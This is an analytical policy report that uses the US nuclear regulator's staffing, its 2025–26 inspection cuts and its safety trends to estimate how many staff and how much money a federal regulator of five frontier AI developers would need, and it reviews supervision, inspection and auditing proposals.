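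In the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, a law meant to speed up the deployment of new reactors, Congress gave the NRC new powers to hire people directly, to pay them more flexibly, and to award bonuses for joining and for good work. GAO found that by July 2026 the agency had used only the bonus power, paying $335,000 to 18 people. Officials said they first had to finish a reorganization and work out which skills the agency would need. They have repeatedly delayed the planning tool for identifying those skills, and in September they expected to finish it by the end of 2026. The NRC also had no measures for judging whether the new powers were helping.

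The NRC mostly lost people who were ready to retire, probably including many of its most experienced staff. An agency that chooses which posts to cut can keep the people it most needs, so the NRC's loss of 500 staff could damage oversight more than a planned cut of the same size.

Resident inspectors seem to have been an exception. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) reports that seven resident offices fell below 90 percent staffing that year, an improvement on previous years. The agency missed its 2025 target for completing baseline inspections. Aird attributes this to the government shutdown that began in October and expects the rating to recover in 2026.

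### What Congress and the President asked for

The ADVANCE Act also required the NRC to tell Congress how it could improve its inspections. In Executive Order 14300, signed on May 23, 2025, President Trump directed the agency to revise the Reactor Oversight Process and its security rules to reduce "unnecessary burdens" and respond to credible risks. The order also called for license reviews to take no more than 12 or 18 months, depending on the type.

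On June 15, 2026, the NRC completed a reorganization that grouped its work around new reactors, operating reactors, and materials and waste. Valve Magazine (2026) links the change to Executive Orders 14300 and 14210, the latter part of the administration's drive to shrink the federal workforce. The reorganization also gave the agency a reason to delay using its new hiring powers while staff were retiring.

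### How the NRC cut inspections

The first inspection cuts took effect on July 1, 2025. Each inspection procedure gives a range for the number of checks. The NRC had expected inspectors to aim for an average figure within that range, but they now aim for the minimum. The NRC manual allows more checks if, for example, the equipment is especially important to risk or the company's performance warrants it. The agency also reduced cybersecurity inspections from once every two years to once every three.

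For the next round of cuts, the staff had planned to improve the performance data that companies report first, and then cut inspections in areas that the new data covered. They dropped the idea after companies replied that the NRC already had access to enough plant data. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* calls dropping it a missed opportunity.

NRC staff reviewed each existing inspection procedure, considering how many problems inspectors had found using it, in total and per hour, how much its subject mattered to safety, and what inspectors thought of it. King, the NRC's executive director for operations, sent the resulting plan to the commissioners in February 2026. The plan merged overlapping procedures and reduced the number of checks in others. For fire protection, the range fell from 16–24 checks to 12–20, so a plant that used to get about 20 checks might now get 12.

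Among its smaller changes, King's plan dropped the separate procedure for flood protection, the subject of the inspectors' success at Fort Calhoun, and required inspectors to cover it under other procedures where needed. It also reduced the time for reviewing boric acid corrosion, which inspectors failed to recognize at Davis-Besse.

The table shows King's estimates for a site with two reactors. The estimates include the changes made in 2025 and the security changes that the staff were proposing separately.

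| Subject | Hours a year before | Hours a year under King's plan | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | 30% |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | 56% |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | 38% |
| Security | 287 | 149 | 48% |
| Event follow-up, performance data and the company's handling of its own problems | 327 | 165 | 50% |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | 38% |

On March 25, 2026, the commissioners approved the plan with two changes (Herrera 2026, *Staff Requirements*). King had wanted to end the team inspections of how companies find and fix their own problems. The commissioners kept them but narrowed their scope, reduced the team from four inspectors to two, and scheduled them every three years instead of every two. King had also proposed a yearly 175-hour engineering inspection to replace a program that averaged 280 hours. The commissioners accepted the 175 hours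 but scheduled the inspection every three years.

In *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, Obadina and Siwy estimate that engineering inspections will take about 58 hours a year under the new schedule, a fifth of the old average. The retained team inspection adds back about 35 hours. On these figures, the baseline comes to roughly 1,163 hours, 42 percent below the old program. The NRC (2026) cited the staff's original estimate of 38 percent when it announced the decision. The actual cut may be slightly smaller, because security inspections could take up to 170 hours and Obadina and Siwy describe the time saved on engineering inspections as available for other oversight.

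Each plant keeps at least two resident inspectors. King's plan cuts a net 232 hours from the residents' own procedures, less than a third of its total reduction, so most of the hours cut come from visiting specialists' work. King expects residents to fill part of the gap by spending 40 to 80 hours a year on engineering inspections and about 60 on other subjects that specialists used to handle. Residents would spend the rest of the freed time on problems at their own site and on covering for absent colleagues, since the regional offices will probably have fewer inspectors to lend.

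These cuts explain little of the fall in staff. King's reduction of 773 hours a year at each of 54 sites comes to about 42,000 hours, the work of about 20 full-time staff. Total inspection effort has been about five times the baseline hours, so the saving might approach 100 full-time staff if travel, preparation and management all shrank in proportion. Most of the 500 had also left before the new program began. The staff losses and inspection cuts came at nearly the same time, so their effects will be hard to separate.

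### What inspectors write down

The commissioners also raised the threshold for recording a problem. Until 2026, inspectors judged whether an issue was "more than minor" partly by comparing it with a list of examples, and they often reached different answers. Under the new test, a problem generally needs to have had some actual impact. An error that causes an unplanned shutdown still counts, but one that only makes a future shutdown more likely is minor. A loss of safety margin is also minor if the equipment can still function.

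Companies must still correct minor problems, but inspectors will document fewer green findings, the least serious of the four grades, in their public reports. The number of findings will therefore fall even if plants are run as before, so it cannot be used to compare safety before and after the change.

### Mock attacks

The NRC has tested plant guards with mock attacks since 1991, and after the September 2001 terrorist attacks it began testing each plant every three years instead of every eight. It supplies the attacking team and laser equipment that registers hits. In April 2026 the commissioners decided to end this arrangement after the current three-year cycle (Safford 2026, *Staff Requirements*). Companies will then run the exercises, and the NRC will watch one at each plant per cycle. The staff must submit a transition plan by June 2028.

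In Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), senior NRC official Jeremy Groom says companies know their plants better than the NRC does, so involving them will make the scenarios more realistic. The NRC will still choose the target inside the plant, but it will stop rating the guards' defense as "effective" or "ineffective" because Groom thinks the labels made both sides care too much about winning.

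A company may learn more from an exercise when the result can't count against it. But it also has an interest in a mock attack that its guards can stop, and it will have more control over the attack than before. Without a rating, it will be harder to tell whether guards perform worse under the new system. Past results are also a poor guide to the future risk from real attacks, because attackers can adapt to a weaker defense.

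### The NRC's case for fewer inspections

King uses four measures to argue that plants have become much safer since the Reactor Oversight Process began in 2000, while inspection hours have hardly changed.

- Accident precursors, events or equipment failures that brought a plant closer to an accident, fell by about 60 percent over 25 years.
- Automatic or manual emergency shutdowns since 2020 have averaged about half the yearly number in the program's first five years, despite a slight recent rise.
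- Findings more serious than green have averaged about 70 percent fewer a year since 2015 than in 2000–2014.
- Results worse than green in the performance data that companies report fell by 86 percent between the same two periods.

Thirteen reactors closed in this time and four started or restarted, but King says that the trends are essentially the same per reactor.

The first two measures are the strongest, because a reactor shuts down whether or not an inspector is watching. For the same reason, King's figure for green findings revealed by something going wrong at the plant, rather than by an inspector, is also useful. These findings fell by 25 to 50 percent over 20 years, depending on the years compared, which is a real improvement but a smaller one than the other trends show.

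The drop in serious findings is harder to interpret. Part of it reflects changes in how the NRC grades security problems. According to King, much of the rest came from plant modifications that make equipment failures less dangerous. The plants are safer as a result, but their owners may not be making fewer mistakes.

The number of findings also depends on how much inspectors look. Green findings reached their lowest point in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and rose again as inspections recovered. The drop is not evidence that plants were safer that year. Fewer inspections after the 2026 cuts could also produce fewer findings, which could then seem to justify the cuts.

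Crowell objects that King's comparison with 2000, which shows inspection hours barely changed, is somewhat misleading, because hours rose to nearly 2,400 between 2007 and 2012 before coming down again. The new baseline is about half of that peak.

Crowell's correction supports the NRC's case in one respect. The agency cut baseline hours by about 16 percent between the peak and 2025, and serious findings became rarer over roughly the same years, so this moderate cut did no obvious harm. However, the 2026 reduction is more than twice as deep, and the earlier cut started from a level that the NRC had raised in response to specific concerns.

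### Objections from inside the agency

Some of the most detailed criticism of the plan comes from commissioners who voted for most of it. Crowell and his fellow commissioner Matthew Marzano (2026), in *Commissioner Marzano’s Vote on SECY-26-0014*, wanted engineering inspections to stay annual. Crowell opposed any further reduction until the NRC had reviewed how the new inspection worked. Wright, in *Commissioner Wright’s Comments on SECY-26-0014*, backed the chairman's proposal for a three-year cycle, which prevailed.

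Marzano objects to how the staff decided which inspections to keep. Engineering inspections are meant to find out how close equipment is to failing, before an emergency in which it has to work. Marzano cites recent discoveries of inadequate maintenance, testing and management of aging equipment. An inspection that leads a company to fix such faults early will rarely produce a serious finding. Most engineering findings are green, so counting only serious ones makes these inspections look less useful than they are.

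Crowell makes a similar argument about the team inspections that King wanted to end. King noted that none of the more serious findings came from these teams. Crowell replied that the teams were meant to judge whether a company's whole system for finding and fixing problems was healthy, and that a healthy system catches problems before they become serious. He also admitted that the inspection had become bloated because the NRC kept adding to it after each incident. Four of the five commissioners supported keeping a smaller version of the inspection.

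The official who reviewed the plan for the NRC's Illinois regional office, which covers Davis-Besse, declined to concur. A dissent about the new threshold for recording problems was submitted with the plan, but the agency has not published it. According to Crowell, a differing staff view was that raising the threshold and ending the team inspections together would let problems grow until they had serious effects. The commissioners kept the teams, which addressed part of this objection. King's own list of drawbacks includes missing some hidden faults and taking longer to notice early signs of declining performance.

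Marzano worried that resident inspectors would have too much to do and lack specialist skills, and the commissioners ordered extra training. They also told the staff to prepare regional inspectors for licensing work "as the agency's resource focus shifts from oversight to licensing". Crowell doubts that people can move between such jobs after a short course, and sees a parallel between this shift and the NRC's preoccupation with licensing before Three Mile Island.

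The NRC had far fewer inspectors stationed at plants in 1979, so the parallel is imperfect. But now, as then, managers are shifting attention toward new reactors because elected officials want more of them, which doesn't show that existing reactors need less attention.

### Was the NRC overstaffed?

NRC chairman Ho Nieh said that the revision would "right-size" oversight, which implies that the old program was too big. Members of Congress made a similar criticism of the whole agency in the 2010s. The duplicated procedures described in King's review are further evidence of waste. If inspectors were checking the same pumps under two headings, cutting the duplicate checks would not reduce safety.

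License review times are another test of whether the NRC had more staff than it needed. If it did, it should be able to lose some without getting slower, and the NRC reports that it has become faster. *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) reports that Basia Sall, the agency's chief data officer, credits AI with part of the improvement. In October 2026 the NRC also introduced fixed caps on its fee for each review, which give it a reason to spend fewer hours on the work.

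The billing figures are consistent with less work per review, but they don't prove it. The NRC billed $126 million in service fees in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, a yearly rate about 21 percent below the $213 million it billed in 2025. Part of the difference comes from the government shutdown, which delayed billing in October and November. The fees also cover inspections, so they don't measure licensing work alone. The agency's quarterly measure of timeliness is a weak guide for new reactors because in some quarters the agency completed no reviews in the categories measured.

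If reviews really are months shorter, that would show that the NRC can process applications with fewer people, perhaps because software now does some of the searching and drafting. It would not show whether reviewers catch as many errors, which is what Premise 2 is about. A mistake in a fast review may stay hidden for years, whereas a license holder notices a slow review at once.

GAO's findings make it hard to accept either that the NRC had too many staff or that it now has too few. The agency has not finished working out what staff it needs, even though it expects a large increase in applications for advanced reactors. Its 2027 budget request calls for more staff than it has now, which suggests that its managers think the current number is too low. The agency may well have had too many people in some jobs and too few in others, an imbalance that retirements would correct only by chance.

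### What safety trends can prove

Good safety results at heavily inspected plants have at least three possible explanations. Companies may have become so careful that inspection no longer adds much, or inspection may be keeping them careful. Safety may instead have improved for other reasons, such as better equipment, pressure from the industry's own inspectors at INPO, and the closure of weaker plants. All three explanations may be partly true, and the trends King cites would look much the same in each case.

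King acknowledges that the NRC cannot calculate from these trends how many inspection hours it needs. The NRC's review of individual procedures has the same weakness, because a procedure that finds few problems may be a waste of time, or companies may be careful in that area because they know inspectors will check it.

Severe accidents are too rare to show soon whether the cuts have made reactors less safe. If, for illustration, each of 94 reactors had a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage in any year, the chance of ten years without such an accident would be *e* to the power of −(94 × 0.0001 × 10), or about 91 percent. If the cuts doubled the risk at every reactor, the chance would still be about 83 percent. A decade without an accident would therefore be only slight evidence that the cuts had done no harm. One accident would be stronger evidence that they had, but it could also have happened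 under the old program.

Accident precursors are more common and could give an earlier warning, but a change in their rate would still take time to detect. If plants together averaged ten a year, two years would produce about 20, and chance alone would often move that total up or down by four or five. The NRC might detect a 50 percent increase in two years but would probably miss one of 20 percent. Weak maintenance or poor engineering can also take many years to cause a failure, as the corrosion at Davis-Besse did.

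The NRC applied the new program everywhere, though it could have learned more by introducing the changes gradually. It could have cut inspection first at half of the sites, chosen by lottery, and then sent independent teams to every site to look for faults that routine inspection had missed. This trial would have shown whether less inspection leaves more faults in place, without waiting for an accident. The agency also canceled a review of the previous engineering inspections that was due in January 2027 and could have provided a baseline.

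The NRC plans to assess the new program by December 2028, two and a half years after the full revision took effect. Crowell asked the staff to decide by the end of 2026 which indicators they would use and what results would count as a sign of harm. The commissioners' joint decision, as Herrera records it, calls for a broad review and allows the NRC to restore inspections if safety declines significantly, but it sets no such criteria. Without them, supporters and critics of the cuts could both cite the same results in 2028 as evidence that they were right.

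The best evidence for Premise 2 still comes from particular cases, such as the flood defenses at Fort Calhoun. These cases justify having skilled inspectors, but neither they nor anything the NRC has published about its recent cuts shows how many faults the five-hundredth extra employee would find.

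## What the ratio implies for a handful of AI developers

Multiplying the NRC's ratio by five frontier AI developers can give a staff of 15 or 620, depending on which version of the ratio one uses. The arithmetic relies on the premise that staffing needs grow with the number of regulated entities and that each developer counts as one entity.

Five is a reasonable number of developers to start with, because five American companies have agreed to let the government test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic first signed such agreements in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones in May 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Adding Meta and Amazon would make seven, while counting only the companies with the strongest models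 might leave three.

### Multiplying by five

The table multiplies four versions of the ratio by five. Each column makes a different assumption about what an AI developer corresponds to.

| NRC staff counted | Developer = reactor | Developer = site | Developer = company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole agency | 137 | 241 | 620 |
| Operating-reactors line with corporate support | 85 | 150 | 386 |
| Operating-reactors line alone | 67 | 118 | 304 |
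| Plant inspection | 15 | 26 | 67 |

For five AI developers, the usual ratio of whole-agency staff to reactors gives 137 staff. Dividing by the 54 sites instead of by reactors raises this to 241. The 620 in the company column is the number of staff for the roughly 23 reactors that five average nuclear companies own.

For a regulator with the NRC's full range of work on existing plants, the second row is the one to use.

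### Fixed and variable staff

All these figures assume that a regulator with a tenth as many entities needs a tenth as many people. A more realistic formula separates the staff who are needed in any case from those whose work grows with the number of entities:

*S* = *F* + *v* × *n*

Here *S* is the total staff, *F* the fixed staff, *v* the variable staff per entity, and *n* the number of entities.

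The NRC's 2027 budget request allows a rough estimate of *F* and *v*. Licensing and oversight account for 748 of the 1,276 FTE in the operating-reactors line. Most of that work is tied to a particular plant, so it can count as variable. Dividing 748 by 54 sites gives a *v* of 13.85 FTE per site.

The other 528 staff can count as fixed: 283 supervisors and support staff, 88 people in research, 54 in event response, 48 in training, 26 in rulemaking, and 29 in international and other work. For five developers, the formula gives 528 + 13.85 × 5, or about 597 staff, compared with 118 by simple proportion.

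| Number of developers | All staff variable | 528 staff fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71 | 570 |
| 5 | 118 | 597 |
| 8 | 189 | 639 |
| 10 | 236 | 667 |
| 54 (the number of nuclear sites) | 1,276 | 1,276 |

Both columns rest on extreme assumptions. In the left column, a regulator of five companies would employ two people to write rules and eight to do research. In the right column, it would keep all 283 supervisors and support staff to manage and assist 314 other people. If that group shrank in proportion to everyone else, it would number about 90 and the total would fall to 404. That figure is a midpoint. Training would also shrink, which would lower the total, but some oversight staff, such as those who design the inspection program, belong with the fixed group, which would raise it.

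These totals exclude corporate support, which adds about 27 percent. With it, the totals for five developers are 150 staff by simple proportion, 513 under the middle estimate, and 759 under the high estimate.

The larger *F* is, the less total staffing depends on the number of developers. Going from five developers to ten doubles the staff under simple proportion but adds only 12 percent if 528 are fixed. In that case, lawmakers would have little reason to limit the number of regulated companies to save money. They would also have a strong reason not to set the budget by ratio, since the resulting staff of 118 could not fill even the fixed posts.

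The formula is more useful for AI than the nuclear numbers in it, especially the 88 researchers.

### Nuclear regulators with fewer reactors

If regulators need many staff regardless of how many reactors they oversee, those with few reactors should have more staff per reactor. Canada and Britain provide a test of this, though the figures used here for both are rounded.

| Regulator | Staff | Operating power reactors | Staff per reactor |
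|---|---|---|---|
| NRC (United States) | 2,606 | 95 | 27 |
| Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission | about 950 | 17 | about 56 |
| Office for Nuclear Regulation (Britain) | about 700 | 9 | about 78 |

The number of staff per reactor rises as the fleet shrinks. A straight line through the American and British figures implies about 500 staff regardless of fleet size, plus about 22 for each reactor. It predicts about 880 staff for Canada, which is within 10% of the actual number.

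But other duties could explain much of the pattern. The Canadian commission regulates uranium mines and the radioactive materials used in hospitals and industry, while the NRC has handed most of that work to the states. Some of Canada's 17 reactors are also shut down for refurbishment at any one time. Britain's office oversees the huge waste and reprocessing site at Sellafield, many closed reactors, naval dockyards, nuclear weapons sites and reactors under construction.

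How much this matters depends on what share of British staff work on the nine operating reactors. If half do, Britain has about 39 staff per reactor, roughly twice the NRC's 17 to 20 on a similar basis. If a quarter do, it has about 19, which is within the NRC's range.

Slovenia has one power reactor, for which the straight-line formula predicts a regulator of more than 500 people, but its nuclear safety administration employs only several dozen. It can manage with so few partly because the reactor is an American design, which lets it use American rules and research, and partly because it buys advice from outside institutes. A regulator therefore doesn't have to do the fixed work itself if it can rely on another organization that does.

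The government that oversees most of the leading AI developers can't count on another country having done that work already, but it can share the work with other countries. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that American and British testers have an agreement to exchange research, and that nonprofit groups around the world use the British institute's testing software.

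### Is a developer a reactor, a site or a company?

AI developers have features of all three nuclear units, though the second half of Premise 3 treats a developer as one entity. OpenAI and Anthropic each employ thousands of people, offer several models at once, and run them in many data centers, often owned by other companies.

A model is the closest counterpart to a reactor. But reactors stay in service for decades and change slowly, while a developer may replace its best model several times a year. A regulator would have to decide whether each new model is more like a new reactor or a modification to an existing one.

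Whether regulators treat a significant change to an AI system as a modification to an existing reactor or as a new reactor could affect the staffing estimate more than the number of developers does. The NRC's 303 licensing staff expect 777 tasks for existing reactors in 2027, or at most about 0.4 FTE each, while an application to build an advanced reactor takes seven FTE in that year alone. If five developers each made ten significant changes a year that needed approval, reviewing them would take 20 people at the rate for modifications and 350 at the rate for new reactors.

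Most of the decisions that make a model safe or dangerous happen outside the data center, in the choice of training methods, tests and safeguards. Data centers resemble nuclear sites in being guarded buildings full of expensive equipment, and they matter for some purposes, especially preventing the theft of models. But the same model can run in several data centers at once, and inspecting each of them would mostly repeat the same work.

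Bank regulators staff by company, assigning a team to each large bank. But the NRC's number of staff per company is a poor guide for AI, because a few companies that own many reactors distort it.

A frontier developer probably most resembles a company with one large site and several reactors of different designs, because its models share managers, staff and security. The site column is therefore the best starting point for estimating the variable staff, though its figures may be too low for a developer with many different models.

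The size of the workforce is another reason to think so. A typical American nuclear plant employs several hundred to a thousand people. If a site with 800 workers accounts for 30 NRC staff, including overhead, then at the same rate a developer with 4,000 employees would account for 150, and five such developers for 750. That is surely too high, because many of a developer's employees sell products or build applications and have little effect on catastrophic risk. But an inspector can't get to know an organization of several thousand people as quickly as one of several hundred.

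### The federal testing center in late 2026

The main American body that tests frontier models is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which is part of NIST. It opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and took its present name in 2026.

Its work is quite different from the NRC's. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of whether their systems could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. It also helps industry write voluntary standards. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so it could see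 what the models could do.

The center does not license or inspect anyone, and nobody has to act on its findings. It does what the NRC calls confirmatory research, which belongs in *F*. Its staff should therefore be compared with a regulator's fixed staff, and the center has almost no equivalent of the NRC's licensing reviewers and inspectors.

Published figures for the center's budget differ mainly because some include a loan. Congress gave the center $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts the total at about $15 million by adding half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. That two-year period ended in September, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI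 safety* (2026) gives the center's allocation in November as $10 million a year.

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* does not list the center's staff separately. It shows funding for 82 FTE across all of NIST's AI work in 2026, and the center is only part of that. The center accounts for $11 million of the $57 million AI budget going into 2027, which would correspond to about 17 FTE if staff were distributed in proportion to money. If each person cost $350,000 including overhead, as IFP assumes for technical staff, $15 million would pay for at most 43. The center therefore probably has between 15 and 45 FTE. Even 45 is only about half of 85, the smallest figure in the full-range row of the first table.

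The center has also been losing people and independence. The administration dismissed one director within days of hiring him in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House, a sizable loss for such a small organization. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated at the end of September, lists six small teams, none of which is hiring.

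Counting only the center's staff leaves out people elsewhere in the federal government who work on AI. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), President Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in June 2026 to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The center also leads a task force on national security risks with participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST. Some of these people may do work that an AI regulator would otherwise need its own staff to do, but the government has not published a total headcount.

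The UK AI Security Institute has almost six times the American center's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, although it too has no legal power to make companies share their models. The EU AI Office, a department of the European Commission with more than 100 staff, can demand information from developers and fine them, among other legal powers.

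### What Congress and others have proposed

For 2027 the administration asked Congress for $27 million for the center, $16 million more than its base. The increase would pay for 34 new posts, but only 25 full-time equivalents in the first year because hiring takes time. The new posts include scientists to run evaluations, specialists in offensive hacking, and engineers, but no inspectors.

With the extra money, NIST planned to publish eight rapid evaluations of frontier models in 2027 instead of four. But in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer. An agency can test models well without publishing the results, but outsiders have little evidence of whether the extra staff are achieving anything if it doesn't publish. Like the NRC, the center is still waiting for Congress to pass its 2027 budget.

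Representative Jay Obernolte of California, who sponsors a bill to establish the center in law, thinks it will need close to $100 million a year. The bill provides $20 million. According to FedScoop, Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a $20 million ceiling set by House appropriators. The $100 million figure was an informed guess, much like the NRC's request for staff before it had finished its reforms after Three Mile Island.

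IFP took a more systematic approach. It listed the tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan gives the center and estimated the cost of each, after talking to organizations that test AI. It concluded that a "limited" center would need $26 million a year and one equipped to do everything on the list would need $84 million. Of the $84 million, the main activities take about $52 million:

- developing tests and standards: $24.6 million
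- monitoring AI progress and running the tests: $13.7 million
- sharing results and working with industry and other countries: $10.2 million
- bringing experts into government: $3.5 million

The rest pays for support staff, computing, contracts and other overhead. At IFP's rate of $350,000 per person, $52 million corresponds to about 150 technical staff. IFP assumes one support employee for every six to ten technical staff, which brings the total to about 170.

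The 150 technical staff in IFP's plan match the number that the site ratio gives for five developers, but this is a coincidence. The ratio covers licensing and inspection as well as fixed work, which doesn't grow with the number of developers, while IFP's plan is almost entirely fixed work. For example, a test of whether a model will help with biological weapons costs about the same to develop whether it is used on three companies' models or ten.

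IFP's figure is therefore better used as an estimate of *F* for AI. The NRC's figures can supply a provisional *v*. Its 13.85 licensing and oversight staff per site become about 23 once supervisors and corporate support are included. Together these give

*S* = 170 + 23 × *n*

or about 240 staff for three developers, 285 for five and 400 for ten. This estimate has the advantage that its fixed part comes from a list of AI tasks. The variable part still assumes that an AI developer needs as much individual attention as a nuclear site, which nobody has tested.

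The fixed part could also be too low or too high. IFP's list doesn't include writing or enforcing binding rules, so a real regulator would need more people. IFP expects that a test can last many years before it needs a major update, so staff who develop tests can later move to running them. If models outgrow the tests every year or two, the regulator would permanently need staff for both jobs. Sharing the work with Britain or other agencies would reduce the number of staff needed.

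Congress could also move much of the variable work outside the government. A draft bill by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan would have the center license private organizations to audit developers. Each developer would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The government would need staff to check the auditors, and the number of federal employees would be an even poorer measure of how much oversight each developer receives. Industry-funded inspectors have the same effect in nuclear power.

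### What the staff would cost

IFP's rate of $350,000 per person is close to the NRC's average of $342,000. IFP starts with a salary of $195,200, near the top of the ordinary federal scale, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other costs. NIST's requested expansion would cost more, about $470,000 for each of the 34 posts. Pay and benefits are only about a third of that in the first year, and much of the rest would go to research contracts, outside services and equipment.

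The table applies both rates to five developers. All the estimates except inspection include supervisors and corporate support.

| Estimate | Staff | At $350,000 each | At $470,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant inspection only, by site | 26 | $9 million | $12 million |
| Simple proportion, by site | 150 | $53 million | $71 million |
| IFP's fixed staff plus the NRC's variable staff | 285 | $100 million | $134 million |
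| NRC fixed staff, with fewer supervisors | 513 | $180 million | $241 million |
| All 528 NRC staff fixed | 759 | $266 million | $357 million |

At the lower rate, the third row matches Obernolte's figure of $100 million. The match suggests that $100 million is a plausible budget for a small regulator and a generous one for a body that only tests models. It doesn't confirm Obernolte's figure, which was for a testing center, because this estimate also covers licensing and inspection. The center's present $10 million would pay for 29 people at the lower rate, but not for any computing they needed beyond what that rate covers.

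Federal salaries may be too low to fill these posts. The jobs NIST has requested for evaluation scientists pay $143,913 or $169,279, and AI companies offer far more. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told Congress that the center has trouble competing for these scientists and suggested recruiting them for limited "tours of duty". They would bring current knowledge, but the center would have to constantly train new staff, and many employees would expect to return to the companies they oversee.

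Higher salaries would be affordable if the law allowed them. Raising the salaries of 50 senior specialists from $195,200 to $500,000 would cost about $15 million a year before benefits, or 15 percent of a $100 million budget. Nuclear companies pay most of the NRC's budget through fees. If the five AI developers paid the whole $100 million the same way, each would owe about $20 million a year. The NRC assigns reactor owners $6.9 million per reactor, so a developer would pay about as much as the owner of three reactors.

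## What supervisors would do inside an AI developer

Most of a resident inspector's tasks at a nuclear plant have a counterpart at an AI developer. The main exception is checking that the company complies with its license, because the federal government does not license AI developers and there is no consensus on what a license should require. Premise 4, that regulators could do comparable work at a developer, is therefore easier to defend for gathering information than for judging it.

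### The case for supervision

Peter Wills argues in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that governments should oversee frontier AI developers roughly as they oversee banks. Supervisors could obtain private information without first opening an investigation, by reading internal documents, sitting in on meetings and interviewing employees at any level. They could also choose how to respond, from giving informal advice to delaying a product.

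The power to ask for information and the power to act on it depend on each other. Officials who may ask for anything still have to choose what to ask for, and a company has little reason to answer fully if the officials can't act on what they learn.

Under this plan, the law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepted supervision. Developers would report regularly on their work, safety measures and test results, and supervisors would follow up on whatever worried them. At first, supervisors would mostly spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's license. They would also learn about models that a developer uses internally but has not released. A regulator that only approved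 releases would miss these models.

Wills favors discretion because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules and the worst risks are still speculative. Supervisors could build expertise now and intervene later if needed. But companies would not always know how to comply, and officials could act arbitrarily or block useful products.

Wills's *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* sets three conditions for using supervision: no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could work. Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three. The first condition is hard to meet because it requires showing that cheaper measures, such as mandatory incident reports, would not be enough.

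### Banks as a closer model

Supervising an AI developer would resemble bank supervision more than nuclear inspection. The hazards at a bank lie mostly in decisions, data and software, which officials can examine remotely. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banking groups. Supervisors of large banks spend most of their time on reports, some of which arrive daily. They also meet regularly with people at every level from the board down, and sometimes examine one subject in depth.

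The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another American bank regulator, tends to station staff permanently inside banks, while British regulators tend not to. Under both approaches, the same people follow one company closely enough to learn how it works, which is also the main benefit of a resident inspector. An AI supervisor could get that benefit without an office at the developer.

The size of the bank teams is a check on the NRC's figure of about 14 licensing and oversight staff per site, and the two numbers are surprisingly close for such different industries. But the bank figure is more than a decade old and leaves out specialists who work across several banks. The largest banks also employ far more people than a nuclear plant or an AI developer.

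Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors focused on individual banks and neglected the dangers from connections between them. Afterwards, they used more "horizontal" examinations, in which they ask the same question at several banks at once. With only five developers to cover, an AI supervisor could do this for almost any subject, such as how each company restricts what its agents can reach on the internet during training.

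### Whole-lab inspection and private audits

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (August 2026) proposes a more intrusive plan called "whole-lab inspection". American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies to verify an agreement to slow AI development. They could enter offices and data centers, question employees, and read company messages, work logs, code and records of computing use, but not change anything. The plan needs no new technology because companies already collect most of this information for their own purposes.

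These inspectors would have an easier job than a safety regulator. They could use records of computing use to check whether a company carried out a large training run that it had promised not to, while a safety regulator would have to judge whether the resulting model is safe to release, which those records can't show. The proposal's precedent is the American and Russian inspectors who counted each other's nuclear warheads, a task with a definite answer. Some of the limits it suggests would take more judgment, such as allowing further training that makes a model safer but not training that makes it much more capable.

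*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the work to private auditors. The auditors would check developers' claims about safety and security, and compare their practices with relevant standards. They would need confidential material, including the inner workings of models, training processes and governance records. They would examine the whole company as well as individual models, because a model can do harm before anyone outside has access to it.

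The proposal defines four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors examine a particular system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It gives auditors more confidential information and covers risks across the company. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, technically or organizationally.

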